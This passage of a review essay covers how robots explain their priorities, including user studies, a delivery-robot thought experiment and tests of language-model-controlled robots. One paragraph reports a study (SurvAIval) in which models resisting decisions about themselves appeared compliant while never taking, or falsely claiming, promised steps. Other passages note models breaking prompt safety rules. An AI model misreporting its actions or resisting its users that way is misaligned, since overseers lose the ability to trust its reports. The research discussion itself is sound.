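Eleven people each spent about seven minutes with the robot in a laboratory living room and tried to find out why it behaved as it did. During each session, the experimenters manually raised its need for energy so that it would go and charge. The robot answered 16 questions about its behaviour correctly and misunderstood another 13. But in nine of the 16 correct answers, the robot said it was currently doing nothing or had no goal, because people had asked about something it had just finished. Only one person got it to elaborate, so at most one explanation mentioned a need.

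People asked many of their questions when the robot drove away from them. It couldn't give a useful answer, because this movement was an automatic response to a command and the program didn't store a reason for it. People rated the explanations as understandable (5.27 on a seven-point scale) but were neutral about whether the explanations helped them understand why the robot behaved as it did (4.0). Stange and colleagues suggest giving the robot a memory of its recent actions and their causes. The delivery robot would need one too, because a colleague may not ask about the delay until the parcel arrives.

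### How people explain agents themselves

Another way to decide what a robot should say is to look at how people explain its behaviour. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain what a car did in short animated videos. In one video, the car turned right at a junction and stopped for pedestrians. The researchers told half the participants that the car was self-driving.

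The researchers asked for several kinds of explanation. A teleological explanation gives the action's purpose, such as stopping to keep pedestrians safe. A mechanistic one gives its cause, such as stopping because the car ran out of fuel. A counterfactual one describes what would have happened if something had been different, such as driving on if there had been no pedestrians. The researchers also asked for plain descriptions, and 38% of these mentioned a purpose anyway.

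A further 382 people then rated the explanations, without being told where the car was going. They rated teleological and mechanistic explanations slightly but significantly higher than counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions, the higher they rated it, and this predicted the ratings better than any other factor measured. Explanations of the self-driving car were no less purposeful than those of the ordinary one and got similar ratings. However, all the raters read in the questions that the car was self-driving, so this result shows how people write about the two kinds of car more than how they judge the explanations. The texts and ratings form a public dataset called HEADD.

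These results seem to contradict the kitchen study, where telling people the goal was almost useless. This is probably because people in the kitchen study already knew the goal, while those rating the car had to work it out. A stranger who sees the delivery robot on its charger may find it useful to hear that it is delivering a parcel, but the colleague who loaded the parcel already knows that.

The ratings also shouldn't discourage designers from using contrastive explanations. The researchers collected the teleological explanations by asking why the car had acted as it did and not in some other way, which is a contrastive question. For the counterfactual explanations, they asked people to change the scene so that the car would act differently, and in some scenes people struggled to think of a change.

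Gyevnar and colleagues don't know whether explanations that refer to a purpose help people predict what a car will do. They cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which a simple program judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Counterfactual explanations, such as how much less the person would have had to drink for the program to decide differently, helped people predict its decisions better than mechanistic explanations did. Citing a purpose may be especially unhelpful for predicting how an agent will resolve a conflict between goals, because each option serves some purpose. From "I wanted to protect my battery", a listener learns which goal the robot put first this time, but not when it would put the other goal first.

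A robot's appearance modestly affects the explanations people expect from it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, 180 people saw a picture of one of three household robots and wrote how it would explain ten chores. The share of explanations that referred to mental capacities such as wanting, knowing or perceiving was 64% for a one-armed machine on wheels, 72% for a small humanoid and 74% for a robot that looked very much like a real woman.

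These shares depend on a broad definition. "The fridge was empty" counted as a reference to perception, because the robot must have noticed it, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted as a desire. People can say such things without thinking that a robot has a mind. Designers may find it more useful to know that people expect ordinary reasons even from a robot that looks like a machine. Only two of the 1,800 explanations named an alternative that the robot had rejected.

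### The questions people ask

People mention alternatives far more often when they ask questions than when they write explanations. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. About a tenth were why-questions, and 28% of those named an alternative, for example by asking why the robot had thrown away the milk without checking first. A robot that explains itself unprompted has no such question to go on, so it has to guess what people expected instead.

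Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions. Why-questions had one of the lowest averages, at 3.58. Questions about potential problems had the highest, at 4.01. These included what the robot would do if it dropped something and how it checked that it was doing the job correctly. Many were what-if questions, whose answers can also reveal a robot's priorities.

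Few people asked explicitly about the robot's priorities. About 1% of questions were about how it decides which task comes first, and some others were about its battery, such as whether it needed to charge. People with little experience of robots were more likely to ask about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, and less likely to ask how it makes decisions and handles problems. The robot may therefore need to explain its decision rule to them without being asked.

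The low rating for why-questions may partly reflect the examples. Most of the robots did ordinary chores successfully, which gave participants little reason to be surprised. Each participant also saw each robot do a particular task only once. Someone who has watched the same robot make a delivery at 30% battery on Monday and recharge at 30% on Tuesday might care much more about why.

### Four explanations of one decision

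Suppose the delivery robot is at 30% battery, the trip uses 20%, the destination has no charger, and the robot goes to recharge. It could explain this in four ways:

1. Action: "I am recharging."
2. Goal: "I want to deliver your parcel."
3. Deciding facts: "My battery is at 30% and there is no charger at the destination."
4. Priority with contrast: "I am recharging and not delivering now because this trip would leave me with 10%. I don't finish a job with less than 15% unless there is a charger where it ends."

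The table shows whether a listener could predict what the robot will do in five later situations. It assumes that the listener knows the circumstances in each one, believes the explanation and remembers it.

| Next situation | What the robot will do | Action | Goal | Deciding facts | Priority with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Recharge | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
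| Charger at the destination | Deliver | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Battery at 40% | Deliver | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shorter trip that uses 10% | Deliver | No | No | No | Yes |
| Urgent medicine | Recharge | No | No | No | Probably |

Stating the action adds nothing to what people can already see. A listener might guess that the robot will do the same in the same circumstances, but wouldn't know which circumstances matter. Stating the goal reassures the colleague that the robot hasn't abandoned the parcel, which helps them predict that the delivery will follow. But a task-first robot has the same goal, so stating it doesn't reveal the robot's priorities.

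The deciding facts are much more useful. If both mattered, changing either one enough should change the decision, so the listener can predict that the robot will deliver when there is a charger at the destination. But they can't tell how much more charge would have been enough. The robot might set off at 35% or wait until 80%.

A listener who is told the robot's priority can work out the other cases. At 40%, the robot would arrive with 20%, which is above its limit, so it will deliver. The same is true of the shorter trip at 30%. The listener can also rule out a task-first robot that overestimates how much battery the trip will use, because the explanation includes the robot's own estimate. Only the urgent medicine is in doubt. The stated rule has no exception for it, but people often leave exceptions out when they state a rule, and a listener may assume that the robot does too. Adding "even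 if the parcel is urgent" would remove the doubt.

The fourth explanation is also by far the longest, and someone walking past the charger doesn't need most of it. The robot could give the deciding facts as it turns towards the charger, and explain its rule if someone asks why it didn't deliver first. It would be worth volunteering the rule once to the colleague who sends parcels every day, ideally the first time the robot sets off on a delivery at 30% battery after previously recharging at that level.

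## Do explanations give people a true picture or only a convincing one?

A colleague may like the explanation of why the delivery robot recharged and feel sure of understanding the robot, but still be wrong about what it will do next time. Only correct predictions show that someone has learned something true about the robot's priorities, and many studies don't test whether people can make them.

### Liking, confidence and prediction

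The usefulness ratings that Wang and colleagues collected in their kitchen study measure how much people like an explanation. Satisfaction scales do the same. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), for example, compares explanations by how satisfied people were and how much they trusted the robot. Asking people whether they understood measures their confidence. To measure whether people can predict the robot's behaviour, researchers have to describe a situation, ask what the robot will do, and check the answer against what it does.

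Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings only tell researchers what people think of an explanation. They suggest several tests of what people can do with one:

- predict the agent's next action;
- pick its goal from a list;
- say what would have to change for it to act differently.

Each test has a weakness. People may guess the next action easily, and an explanation that mentions the action or the goal gives the answer away. For the delivery robot, the goal test also couldn't distinguish the task-first version from the reserve-first version, because both have the same goals. The last test comes closest to measuring whether people understand the robot's priorities, because someone who says that the robot would have delivered if there had been a charger at the destination has learned an important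 part of its rule.

Ratings can also depend on things that have nothing to do with the explanation. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed experiments in which a simulated robot scouted buildings and advised people whether to put on protective gear. The robot's sensor readings were scripted, so people with the same version got the same advice, and their results differed only because of their own choices. In the first experiment, with 199 people, those who chose correctly more often rated the robot as kinder and more principled. People who made 20 percentage points more correct choices rated the robot's benevolence about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. People may likewise rate the delivery robot's explanation more highly if their parcel happens to arrive on time.

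Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how a package-carrying robot moved around a small grid, and collected both ratings and predictions from them. The robot lost points for each action and for crossing mud, and gained points for passing through recharge stations. Coloured shapes stood in for the mud and the stations, so people couldn't rely on what they already believed about batteries. They predicted the robot's path in new grids straight after the teaching, and the 30 who came back did so again a day or so later.

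Some participants also had to explain their reasoning or correct a wrong path during the lessons. This had no significant effect on their predictions or on how much they thought the lessons had improved their understanding. In pilot sessions, Narayan noticed that people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A test that exposes a mistake should teach them more, so designers who rely on these ratings could choose the less useful lesson.

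### Putting video clips in order

Rossi and colleagues developed a test of legibility that doesn't rely on ratings. Participants see short clips of a robot doing a task, shown in random order, and earn up to 6 points for putting them in the right sequence. They get another point each for naming the robot's intention and saying what it will do next. They also rate how hard it was to identify the intention, but this doesn't count towards the score.

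The researchers tried the test on 86 people, using 12 videos, some of which had keywords added as explanations. People scored significantly lower on the videos with keywords ($p = 0.020$). This doesn't show that the keywords confused them, because no video appeared both with and without keywords. One of the lowest-scoring videos had keywords, but it was also among the longest and had poor lighting and resolution.

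Most of the points are for working out the robot's routine. A robot has to pick up a cloth before putting it down, so people can often work out the order from the objects alone. Someone who saw clips of the delivery robot loading a parcel, docking at its charger, leaving the charger and handing over the parcel could score a perfect 8 without knowing why it charged before the delivery. They would only have to order the clips, say that the robot meant to deliver the parcel and predict that it would drive away.

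In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi used the test to compare short and detailed explanations. Participants watched videos of a robot folding or moving cloths. Some saw explanations throughout, while others saw them only when the robot did something unexpected. Of 85 people, 58 passed the attention checks, although the reported group sizes add up to 59.

| Explanation | People | Average score out of 8 |
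|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 6.63 |
| Short, throughout | 10 | 7.19 |
| Detailed, throughout | 14 | 5.75 |
| Short, only for unexpected actions | 8 | 5.95 |
| Detailed, only for unexpected actions | 6 | 6.73 |

Nair and colleagues suggest that a short explanation is enough, but they found no statistically significant differences, and with groups this small, one or two people could have changed the ranking. The explanations also gave no reasons. A short one was "Folding the cloth" and a detailed one was "Taking one end of the cloth to fold". Captions like these may help people put clips in order, but the results provide little evidence about how long a robot's reason for a decision should be, or when the robot should give it.

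### When people don't believe the reason

People who get no good reason for odd behaviour may make one up. Psychologists use the term "phantom costs" for the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, tested whether people also imagine phantom costs when a robot makes the offer. A man or a small humanoid robot, Nao, offered people a cookie, saying it was left over from eating with friends. In half the cases, the offer also included $2 for eating the cookie.

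The researchers presented the offer to 466 people online, using a photo and a written scenario, and to 224 people at a university in New Zealand, where a hidden operator controlled the robot. The table shows the share who accepted, calculated from the paper's statistical model.

| Who made the offer | Cookie alone | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, online | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, online | 53% | 40% |
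| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |

The money made people less likely to accept in all four comparisons, and each drop was statistically significant.

Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, tested the same idea with a parking spot. They asked 664 people to imagine that a man or one of five robots pointed out a free space and, in some cases, offered them $10 to park there. The $10 raised suspicion from 3.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale and lowered acceptance by about 17 percentage points. The researchers attribute a 28-point drop to suspicion, partly offset by an 11-point rise that suspicion doesn't explain. People were also more likely to explain a robot's offer by what the robot wanted or intended when the offer included money.

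Suspicion doesn't always put people off. In a car-buying simulation the same group ran with 855 people, bigger discounts made buyers more suspicious but also more willing to buy.

One weakness of the cookie experiment was that robots don't eat and few people think they have friends. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) therefore repeated it online with 292 people and asked how plausible the reason was. Its plausibility averaged 5.45 on a seven-point scale when a man gave the reason and 2.75 when the robot did. People who found the reason more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the agent more and were more likely to take the cookie.

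Each extra point of plausibility multiplied the odds of accepting by 7.68, but this figure probably applies only to the man. The statistical model allowed the effect to differ between the two agents. If the man was the baseline, as the model's other results suggest, each point multiplied the odds by only about 1.5 for a robot offering a cookie without money.

It is also unclear whether plausibility caused the differences. The researchers gave everyone the same reason, and participants rated it only after deciding about the cookie and judging the agent's intentions, so someone who was already suspicious could have rated the reason lower. Plausibility also can't be the only factor, because in the 2024 experiment people online accepted the cookie more often from the robot than from the man, although the reason was presumably just as odd coming from a robot then.

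People would probably find "I'm tired" from the delivery robot as hard to believe as the cookies with friends. "My battery is low" suits a robot so well that few would question it, even if the robot had stopped for some other reason. Lebrun and colleagues warn that designers could use a robot's appearance to lower suspicion and hide malicious intentions. Designers could use a believable excuse in the same way.

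### Reporting what the robot is doing

A robot can avoid giving false reasons by reporting only its current state. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, tested this kind of reporting with 30 people who asked for a drink or a snack and waited while a robot fetched it from another room. Each person tried this both with and without updates. For the updates, a humanoid robot beside the person announced each stage, such as searching or grasping, and showed progress on a screen.

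| | No updates | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 4.31 |
| Dependability, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.36 | 4.18 |
| Share of the time spent attending to the task | 15.8% | 84.6% |
| Total time | 196 s | 187 s |

All the differences except the one in total time were statistically significant, and 83% of people preferred the updates.

The clarity score came from people's own ratings of how well they understood the system, and the experiment didn't test whether they could predict its behaviour. The researchers measured attention from video, by how long people faced areas relevant to the task. There was much less to look at without updates, so the rise in attention shows that the updates held people's attention, which isn't the same as understanding. The version with updates also asked for permission to try again after a failure, which may have made the robot seem more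 dependable. Zhao and colleagues could have tested prediction by asking participants what the robot would do if it couldn't find the snack they wanted.

Like a battery display on the delivery robot's lid, such updates can be perfectly accurate and still leave out the robot's priorities.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to the listener, without being faithful to how the robot decided. Studies with human participants usually test how an explanation comes across, not whether it is faithful. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight studies about robots and theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. Using seven criteria for explanations, they credited all eight studies with assessing plausibility, but none with assessing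 faithfulness or coverage (whether the system can explain every relevant case).

The scoring was rough, so the credits are weak evidence of how good the explanations were. Any study that tested people counted as assessing plausibility, and any with at least 100 participants counted as assessing whether explanations were consistent. The lack of credits for faithfulness is more informative, because a study only had to examine the system's internal reasoning to get one, and the reviewers reported that none did. None of the seven criteria covers prediction, so a study could meet them all without showing that anyone could tell what the robot would do next.

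There is a good case for simplifying what a robot tells people. A fully faithful account of a decision might include estimated battery use, route costs and the order in which the program checked its plans. Few people waiting for a parcel would want to hear all of this, and a short reason they can remember may help them more. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) points out that explanations tied to a robot's internal model work only for people who know that model well.

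An explanation can mislead people when it replaces the real reason with a simpler one. Suppose the reserve-first robot tells people, "I recharge whenever my battery is below 35%," although its program contains no such threshold. This explanation is short, believable and correct for the usual 20% trip to a room without a charger. If the destination has a charger or the trip is longer, people who rely on the explanation will predict the wrong decision.

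An explanation based on real behaviour can also mislead. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated delivery robot that loses one point for each step and three for crossing mud. Someone who sees it take two extra steps to go around the mud may conclude that it avoids mud, and expect it to take four extra steps when the muddy area is wider. Instead, it will drive straight through, because it would lose four points by going around and only three by crossing. "I avoid mud" would be a natural explanation of the first trip, but it would lead to the wrong prediction for the second.

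A designer can shorten an explanation without making it false. "There's no charger there, and I'd arrive with too little in reserve" leaves out the 15% figure, but both facts it gives affected the decision. Listeners can tell that they don't know how much is too little, and can ask. The 35% threshold explanation gives them no reason to ask, and an owner who believed it might fit chargers in every room and still expect the robot to recharge before each low-battery trip.

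Engineers can check whether the delivery robot's explanations are faithful by reading its rule or rerunning the robot under different conditions, although this is harder when a language model makes the decisions.

### A test for the delivery robot

Researchers could test whether an explanation gives people a true picture by asking them to predict what the robot will do in cases they haven't seen. The researchers would first run the robot through every case, so they could check the predictions against what it did rather than what its designers think it does.

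Everyone would then watch the robot recharge at 30% before a trip that uses 20%, with no charger at the destination. One group would hear the robot's real rule about its 15% reserve. Another would hear that it recharges whenever its battery is below 35%, and a third would hear nothing. All three would then predict what the robot will do in these cases:

| Battery at start | Battery the trip uses | Charger at destination | What the robot does | Prediction from the 35% explanation |
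|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | No | Recharges | Recharges |
| 40% | 20% | No | Delivers | Delivers |
| 30% | 25% | No | Recharges | Recharges |
| 30% | 20% | Yes | Delivers | Recharges |
| 30% | 10% | No | Delivers | Recharges |
| 50% | 40% | No | Recharges | Delivers |

Someone who applied the 35% explanation perfectly would get three of the six cases right, the same as the average from tossing a coin. A test of only the first three cases would give them a perfect score, so the choice of cases matters as much as the number. Lee and colleagues found that choosing demonstrations to correct people's likely mistakes improved their predictions in difficult cases but made them worse in easy ones, so a test needs both kinds.

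The group that heard the real rule might also make mistakes. In the last case, they have to work out that the robot would arrive with 10% and remember that this is below its limit. If many people answer wrongly, the designers could try a simpler wording of the same rule and test it on the same cases.

Participants should also rate how much they liked the explanation and how well they thought they understood the robot. They should do this before learning how many predictions they got right, since the findings of Gurney and colleagues suggest that knowing this would affect the ratings. The researchers could then see whether participants rated the 35% explanation as highly as the real rule even though it led to worse predictions. A second set of cases a day later, like the one Narayan used, would show how much of the rule people remembered by the time they sent another parcel.

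## What changes when a language model makes the robot's decisions?

Engineers can check the delivery robot's explanations against its reserve rule because somebody wrote the rule down. If a language model made the robot's decisions, there might be no written rule to check against. A language model learns to continue text by training on huge amounts of it, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions. In a robot, the model receives a description of the situation and writes the name of the next action. It can also write a fluent reason for that action, even if that reason didn't influence the choice.

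### Written and learned priorities

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a design with written priorities. When a vehicle's battery drops below 15%, the program sets a goal of recharging. It lists the options, such as two charging stations and the home base, checks which ones the vehicle can reach, and picks the most useful according to its value system. An engineer could display the 15% limit, which would stay the same until someone edited it.

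In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 model chose each action for two robots. The model worked from a prompt, a long set of instructions in ordinary language that described the robot, its surroundings, the available actions and some safety rules. One of the robots, Valdemar, scans plants in a garden. In a simulation, the researchers started it with a low charge and made the battery drain faster than usual. In repeated trials, the model interrupted the scanning round when the battery reading changed to "low", sent the robot back to its charger, and later resumed where it had stopped.

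An observer could easily learn that much. But the prompt didn't specify how full the battery should be before the robot left again. The model chose different targets on different runs, typically 80%, 90% or 100%. When a conventional robot such as R5 acts differently in what looks like the same situation, some hidden condition has usually changed, such as the time since it last slept. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a robot run by one can act differently even when nothing has changed.

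The model also checked for events only between actions. If the battery ran low just after the robot set off for a distant plant, the robot would finish the drive before turning back. An observer might conclude that the robot had prioritised the scan over its battery, but the model would not yet have received the new reading.

Observers can't reliably predict what the robot will do by reading its prompt either. A user asked the other robot, which has an arm, for any tool that would drive a screw, and it found a screwdriver and a power drill. The prompt included a warning that the screwdriver was harder to grasp, but the model chose the screwdriver because it was lighter. The arm would have hit the table if the user hadn't pressed the emergency stop. Lima and colleagues often had to repeat safety rules in several parts of the prompt, and the model still broke them occasionally.

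### A robot vacuum that delivers butter

In October 2025, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, tested six models on a small wheeled robot, essentially a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The model in control could drive, turn, take photos, look at a map, send messages and dock at the charger. It had six tasks:

1. Search: find some packages near the exit.
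2. Infer: work out which package contains butter.
3. Absence: notice that the person waiting for the butter has left their desk.
4. Wait: deliver the butter and make sure the person has taken it before going back to charge.
5. Plan: reach the kitchen in steps of no more than 4 metres.
6. Full delivery: fetch the butter from the kitchen, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes.

Each model tried each task five times. For comparison, three people steered the same robot using a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance. The table shows how often the models and the people completed the tasks.

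| | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Full delivery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
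| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Each task was attempted five times, so one lucky run raises the score by 20 percentage points. The researchers attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on the planning task to luck, because the robot kept failing to get through walls and happened to drift round a corner.

Newer models have since superseded all of these, and a different test suggests how fast they have improved. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that in August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog without human help. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had completed, in under ten minutes, the four programming tasks that both human teams had managed. The faster team, which had Claude's help, had needed about three hours. The newer model still couldn't control the dog precisely enough to bring back a beach ball.

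Both tests measure skill, but an observer can mistake a lack of skill for a priority. In one attempt at the waiting task, Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived and docked six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. The model had probably failed to allow for the time someone needed to lift the butter off the tray, but an onlooker might think the robot had put charging ahead of the delivery. If the robot left just as quickly when told to wait in the kitchen after the delivery instead of docking, charging would be an unlikely reason for leaving so soon.

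### What a model wrote when the dock failed

While the researchers were still setting up the test, the robot's battery ran down to 19% and its charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was in control and kept receiving the instruction to redock. At first it sensibly reported that docking had timed out and recommended that someone check the dock. After more than 20 failed attempts, it announced in one message that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos", and it was writing pages of mock error messages, notes from a robot's therapy session and reviews of an imaginary musical about docking.

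The text is poor evidence of the model's priorities, even if it reads like a fear of running out of power. The model had been told to dock, so it would have kept trying even if it gave its battery no importance. It also had no other job to give up, so its goals never conflicted.

The repetition may explain the style better than the low battery does. A language model continues the text it is given, and by then that text consisted largely of its own increasingly absurd reports of the same failure. Researchers could test this by having a model with a full battery try more than 20 times to send a message that never goes through. If it produced similar comedy, the low battery would be an unlikely cause. To learn how the model ranks charging against delivery, they would need to give it a working charger and a waiting delivery.

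Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt but wrote nothing as theatrical. The episode prompted the researchers to test whether a low battery would lead models to do things they shouldn't, and the models responded differently from one another.

### Household conflicts

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests conflicts between goals on a much larger scale. In its main example, a household robot finds water on the hallway floor and a woman crouching against the wall in tears. It could mop up the water, which would put physical safety first, or comfort the woman.

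The researchers had language models write 16,000 such situations. For variety, they based the households on people from 64 countries in the World Values Survey and changed the room and the time of day. For each situation, language models proposed up to 17 actions, each meant to serve a different value, and wrote how the people affected might react. They then used these reactions to label the value behind each action. An image generator drew the scene as the robot would see it. After automatic filtering and one researcher's check of the images, 8,707 situations and 59,612 actions remained.

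Ten image-processing models used in robotics then chose one action as the most appropriate. They tended to choose actions that favoured safety or fitted in with people's routines, and to pass over those that protected privacy or sensitive information. Each model was given each situation five times, with the actions in a different order each time, so a bias towards the first option can't explain the pattern.

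The researchers also told the models which value to put first. When this was the value a model's own choice had already served, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time, compared with about 35% for random guessing. So even when told to keep to the same value, the models switched to a different one in at least a fifth of cases.

When the instruction conflicted with a model's own choice, the models picked a suitable action only 13% to 25% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 20%. A model that always repeated its first choice would have scored zero, so the models did change their choices, but they seldom chose an action that served the requested value. Misunderstanding explains only part of this, because even when a model could correctly name the value behind an action, it scored between 16% and 29% in these cases.

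Most of the models were small, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), so larger ones might follow such instructions much better. Training one of the smallest models on part of the collection raised its score on conflicting instructions from 18% to 78%. The models also chose from a written list, whereas a robot in a real home would have to generate the options itself.

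If the owner of a delivery robot run by a language model adds "deliver urgent medicine before protecting your battery reserve" to its prompt, the robot may still not follow the instruction. The owner would need to test it by giving the robot a parcel of medicine when its battery is low. With a planner, editing the rule would be enough to change the decision.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Observers can also ask the model what it prioritises. Economists call the answer a stated preference, and they call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference. The two often differ in people, and researchers have found similar gaps in language models.

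In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each worded in ten ways, and then gave them specific cases. One question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching cases, a self-driving car would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved and hit one person, or two in another version. Between the general question and the cases, the share of choices that fitted a principle shifted by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed its position completely.

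Some of these shifts may be reasonable. Someone who would sacrifice one life to save five might hesitate to sacrifice two. Some of the general questions were also about what people do, such as whether they put looks before money when they choose a partner. A model could answer such a question accurately and still choose differently when told to play a particular person.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how much a model's ranking of values depends on the way researchers ask. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, then derived a second ranking from each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

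When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the ranking they stated in general comparisons and the ranking inferred from their decisions in dilemmas was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the general comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the stated ranking included only preferences on which the model chose a side. But when they could also give these answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Some models hardly ever chose a side, which left too few decisions to rank.

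The right answer to a question about a robot's priorities can be "it depends", as it would be for the reserve-first delivery robot. The owner can avoid that answer by asking what the robot would do on a particular trip, and can then compare its answer with what it does on that trip.

The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking into its prompt before it faced the dilemmas. This reminder should have brought the model's choices closer to the ranking if the ranking described its priorities well. A few models' choices did match their rankings more closely, but many matched less closely, including those of the Claude models. Having a robot recite its priorities before each decision may therefore not make it act on them.

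### Checking a stated reason

A robot run by a language model can produce far more explanation than a planner that uses templates. The model that ran Valdemar wrote out its plans as it worked, which could help an operator follow the job. However, *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such records as long, unstructured and hard for people to interpret at scale.

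The model's explanations can also be wrong. Lima and colleagues gave their model explicit error reports whenever an action failed, and warn that without these it might make up plausible but incorrect causes. A model may also misreport its own actions. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on decisions about the models themselves. In 43% of the cases where a model resisted the outcome its user needed, the conversation looked compliant but the model never took the step it had promised to take or claimed to have taken.

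An engineer can catch a false claim about what a robot did by checking its log. To test a claim about why the robot did it, the engineer still has to change the factor given as the reason and see whether the decision changes. A language model can act differently from one run to the next, so the engineer has to repeat each case many times.

Suppose a language model runs the delivery robot. At 30% battery, before a trip that uses 20%, it sends the robot to recharge and writes, "There is no charger at the destination." The engineer runs three versions of the situation 20 times each and gets these invented results:

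| Charger at destination | Instructions | Recharged first |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 18 of 20 |
| Yes | Original | 17 of 20 |
| No | Reworded, same meaning | 9 of 20 |

Adding a charger hardly changed the decision, so the stated reason would be unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. The wording of the instructions mattered much more, though no passenger or colleague would think to ask about it. If the robot had recharged twice in the second case and 18 times in the third, the engineer could trust the explanation much more.

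### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone can show only so much, so researchers can also examine the numbers that a language model computes as it works. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both in GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move one square at a time through a grid with walls to reach a goal.

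The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. On another grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it, the model took the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

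An observer who saw only these detours might conclude that collecting keys was one of the model's goals. A robot run by a language model might make similar detours to chargers, since the model's training text probably contains many stories of robots that need to recharge. If the robot stopped at chargers with a nearly full battery, it would look very cautious, even though nobody had told it to keep charge in reserve.

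To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The reconstructed maps usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but showed the walls only vaguely.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on this map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The owner of a delivery robot that recharges too early would need to make the same distinction.

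The 57.9% figure probably overstates the case. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lead equally well to the goal, so even a badly reconstructed map would make many wrong moves look right by chance. The figure was 88% on the most open grids where the model made mistakes and 37% in mazes, as chance would produce. Mistakes on the map may also come from the second network rather than the model. The model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstruction.

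It is also unclear whether the model used this internal map to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the internal activity where they had read the map, but only at a single stage of processing, the model's choices didn't change. They could shift its choices only by altering every stage at once, and only at certain points in the text. If the model doesn't rely on the map, the map could fit the behaviour without showing what produced it, as a plausible explanation can.

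### Language models as stand-in observers

A robot could also use a language model to predict how people will interpret its behaviour. Before moving, it would describe its plan to the model and ask whether an onlooker could tell where it was going. This would take much less time and money than testing each plan on people.

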